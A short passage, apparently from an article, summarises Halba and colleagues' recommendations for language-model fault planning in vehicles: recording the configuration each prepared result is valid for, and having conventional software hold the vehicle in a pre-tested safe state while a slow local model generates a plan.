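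Prepared results become outdated when somebody moves a cable or replaces a part, so the software should record the configuration for which each result is valid. Preparation also can't cover unforeseen faults. For those, Halba and colleagues recommend that conventional software put the vehicle into a safe state while the language model generates a plan. The local models in their experiment typically took between 45 seconds and just over four minutes per trial. Engineers have to test the safe state in advance, because the crew won't have time to check it when they need it.
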